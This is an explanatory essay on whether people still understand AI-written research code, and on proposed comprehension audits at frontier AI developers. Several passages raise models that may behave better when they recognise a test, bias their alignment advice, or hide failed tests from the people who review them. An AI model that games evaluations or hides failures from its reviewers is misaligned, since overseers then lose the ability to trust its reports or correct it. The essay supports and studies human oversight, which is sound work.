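Tasks that need human help aren't rare yet in AI research. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The September edition says that people still set the research priorities, judge the results and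 decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He lets AI do over a weekend the coding that used to take him a week, but he wouldn't let it design a whole complex system.

Noticing the exceptions may be harder, because people who learn what went wrong only from a model's report will miss whatever the model leaves out. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, is not opposed to machine checking; he was an early developer of Lean. But in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), he writes that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he adds that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world".

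Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says that people have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy wrote. He thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks can't establish how common this is, but Selsam's account is more credible because he is admitting to a habit he presents as part of the danger.

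He worries most about the checks themselves, because he thinks models are becoming so aware of their situation that future tests will reveal almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. He also fears that models may soon bias the advice they give about alignment, if they don't already. If he is right, people are coming to rely more on machine checks that are becoming less trustworthy.

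### The least a person needs to know

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that for oversight to remain meaningful, a person in a given role, working with AI assistance, must keep a minimum of task-relevant understanding. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They call oversight below this threshold "empty oversight", in which the person still clicks "approve" but could no longer take control if something went wrong.

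They expect oversight to collapse fairly suddenly. In normal operation, the AI makes up for what the person doesn't know, and the tests pass. If a data loader starts dropping records, for example, someone has to work out which assumption failed, and people discover only then that nobody can. More accurate AI wouldn't necessarily help, because people who rarely see a failure get little practice at diagnosing one and little warning that their understanding has faded.

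To meet the threshold, a developer has to be able to reason about how the system can fail, what its architecture is for, and which conditions must always hold, such as every record appearing exactly once. She can forget the syntax of a programming language, and nobody has to follow every step of the AI's reasoning. The threshold also doesn't limit how much a team automates.

This account is plausible for one engineer facing an outage, but Lin and colleagues argue that the collapse is sudden without measuring it. A team may lose its understanding more gradually, as one person after another loses touch with the code. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the framework includes regular checks done without AI help but doesn't specify how to apply them at a leading AI developer.

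When software breaks, another agent can often diagnose the bug, so a team may reasonably decide that nobody needs to understand an internal dashboard. This argument for machine checks is much weaker for software that trains, tests or monitors models, because a fault there can also corrupt the evidence that people would use to judge the agents. Bodkin and colleagues want the people who approve AI research to understand it until someone makes a strong case that AI review is sufficient.

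### The comparison with compilers

Programmers already depend on machine instructions that their compilers produce and almost nobody reads. Chan and colleagues use compilers as an analogy to suggest how automation might improve oversight. High-level languages let people write more complex software than they could in assembly, a notation close to machine instructions, and the software still behaves roughly as they intended. Chan and colleagues add that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

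People have good reasons to trust a mature compiler. A programming language gives source code a fairly exact meaning, so there is a right answer for the compiler to preserve. The same source and settings normally produce the same instructions. A popular compiler handles a huge number of programs, so its bugs tend to be found, and each fix helps all its users. When an instruction is wrong, the maintainers can trace it to the rule that produced it, because people wrote the rules.

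AI-written code is rarely based on a source with an exact meaning. For example, the request "Make data loading faster" doesn't specify how well the loader should shuffle. The agents that ported Bun had something close to an exact source, because they were translating a complete program, but they still introduced at least 19 bugs. A formal specification can also supply an exact meaning, if someone puts in the effort to write one correctly.

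An agent may also write two different programs from the same request. A programmer can delete compiled instructions and rebuild them from the source, but if the engineer deleted the agent's 2,000 lines and kept only her request, the agent might write a loader that shuffles differently.

A widely used model builds up a track record, as a compiler does, but each user gets different code, so a bug in one user's program may exist nowhere else. New models also arrive so often that some of the record is soon out of date. Current interpretability methods can only sometimes trace a bad line to its cause inside the model, and usually for one token at a time. Unlike a compiler, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

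Programmers who never read machine instructions still read the source code, so even a perfect compiler wouldn't settle the dispute. If engineers stop reading source code too, they need a higher-level description that they do understand, such as a precise specification with thorough tests. The comparison to compilers is reasonable for teams that have this, but if a team has only a few prompts and a passing test suite, possibly no one understands the program at any level.

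### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors would examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it, much as in a thesis defence.

The auditors would work inside the company for months. They would need expert technical knowledge, and the company would train them much as it trains new staff. They would follow code changes, experiments, planned releases and use of computing power, along with warning signs such as falling comment rates.

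The auditors would then select a contribution, a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. It might include hundreds of commits across many pull requests. They could choose it at random, because it is important, or because something suggests that nobody read it. They would study the code and the records before telling the people responsible. If they found good evidence of understanding at this stage, they could drop the audit, unless they had picked the contribution at random.

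The team would get only short notice of the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes. Its members would explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it could fail. They could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or compose answers. They would also have to point out anything they had learned only after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

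An auditor might ask the engineer what order the new loader delivers records in. "It shuffles them" would be a reasonable first answer, and the auditor could then ask whether two neighbouring records can ever end up far apart. If the loader only picks a random starting point and reads on from there, wrapping around at the end, they almost never do. An engineer who had only skimmed the code probably wouldn't know that.

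She wouldn't have to answer everything herself. The team would pass if, for each question about the design, the code or the process, at least one member could answer adequately. The standard for findings and the analysis of results would be a little lower. A gap in a less important part, or one left by a colleague who had recently quit, could lead to a conditional pass with a deadline for closing the gap. The team would fail if it had one critical gap, or a pattern of smaller ones in an important part.

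The grade measures understanding rather than quality. In one of the paper's invented examples, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline still passes because its members can explain exactly what they put off.

After a failure, the team would stop developing the contribution, and the company would pause every release that depends on it, including internal ones. An executive would be responsible for fixing the problem, and the pause would last until the auditors had verified the fix. The team could appeal to a review board, but the pause would normally continue during the appeal. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw the affected releases.

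### How many audits are enough

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how many random audits would reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a team would fail the audit for a share *p* of all contributions. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that *n* audits all end in a pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance *q* of catching at least one failure, the auditors need

n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

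With a failure rate of 10% and a wanted chance of 99%, this gives 43.7, so they need 44 audits. The last row of this table extends the figures of Bodkin and colleagues to a failure rate of 1%:

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much code the company writes, which is the method's great advantage. If output grew eightfold, 44 audits would still be enough to detect a 10% failure rate. But 44 passes in a row would be poor evidence that failures were very rare, because that would happen about 10% of the time with a failure rate of 5%, and about 64% of the time with a rate of 1%. Auditors would have to follow up warning signs to find isolated failures.

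### Why model internals are exempt

A team could pass the audit without being able to explain why the model it trained behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues require contributors to understand the architecture, the code and the process thoroughly, but to understand model internals and the root causes of model behaviour only to the level that "prevails in the industry". They do this because nobody has a thorough understanding of either. If auditors demanded it, every team would fail, and the audit couldn't distinguish careful teams from careless ones.

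The exemption is sensible, but it means the audits protect only the understanding people could have had. The engineer might explain every line of her data loader and still not know whether the agent that wrote it tends to hide failed tests. Finding that out takes alignment audits and interpretability. But the standard could rise over time. If circuit tracing became routine, auditors could expect a team to have used it.

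### Objections

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading developer. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules are immature and propose a pilot of 22 audits with no binding consequences. They want two auditors, grading separately, to agree at least 90% of the time. That level of agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but not that they are right. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, that could mean everyone understood their work or that the audits missed the gaps.

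A version of the planted-fault method could help with this. The company could secretly include some people who had only skimmed a contribution and see whether the auditors failed them.

The pilot would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours, plus about 150 hours from the company's staff. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed for a researcher, that comes to about $170,000, close to the cost of 11 days of computing for Sumner's agents. Leading developers can easily afford this, so the main drawback is more likely to be delay when a team fails. It may also be hard to find enough outsiders who know frontier AI research well enough to do the audits.

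Keeping auditors independent is harder. Outside auditors may depend on a developer for income or access, and internal ones may face pressure not to delay a release. A developer racing competitors could also gradually lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a review board should oversee the auditors. In the strongest version of their proposal, the developer couldn't choose the auditors. But such rules are hard to secure while audits remain voluntary, as Bodkin and colleagues partly concede when they call external mandates the best protection against competitive pressure.

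Teams may also rehearse their answers. Short notice, follow-up questions and records from the time of the work should make this harder, but some teams that should fail would probably still pass. If 30% of them did, a true failure rate of 10% would be measured as 7%, and the auditors would need 64 audits instead of 44 for the same 99% chance.

Some preparation for an audit would be welcome, however. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. An engineer who reads the loader carefully before merging it, because an auditor might ask about it, has done what the audit is meant to encourage.

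The engineer could also become a scapegoat for a system she was never given time to understand. The proposal therefore makes the team responsible as a group and bars the company from punishing individuals for a poor result. This may be hard to enforce when a failed audit has delayed an important model.

### What developers and laws require

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also called for governments to require this. Such access would make comprehension audits much easier, since auditors need to see the code and meet the people who approved it. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither commitment includes testing human understanding.

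Existing standards don't fill the gap. Both companies are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the standard covers whether management processes exist, not what staff understand. The most extensive published proposal for auditing AI developers, by Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026), would let auditors interview staff to learn how processes work in practice, but not to test their knowledge.

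Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for human understanding. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. It doesn't specify how much those people must understand, and it doesn't require a developer's researchers to explain their own code. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that requires the people responsible for frontier AI to demonstrate their understanding before they may continue.

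Other industries have such rules. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must pass an examination to get a licence, and pilots must meet certification standards. Examiners in those fields can rely on well-established theory about how the machines work, which nobody yet has for large AI models.
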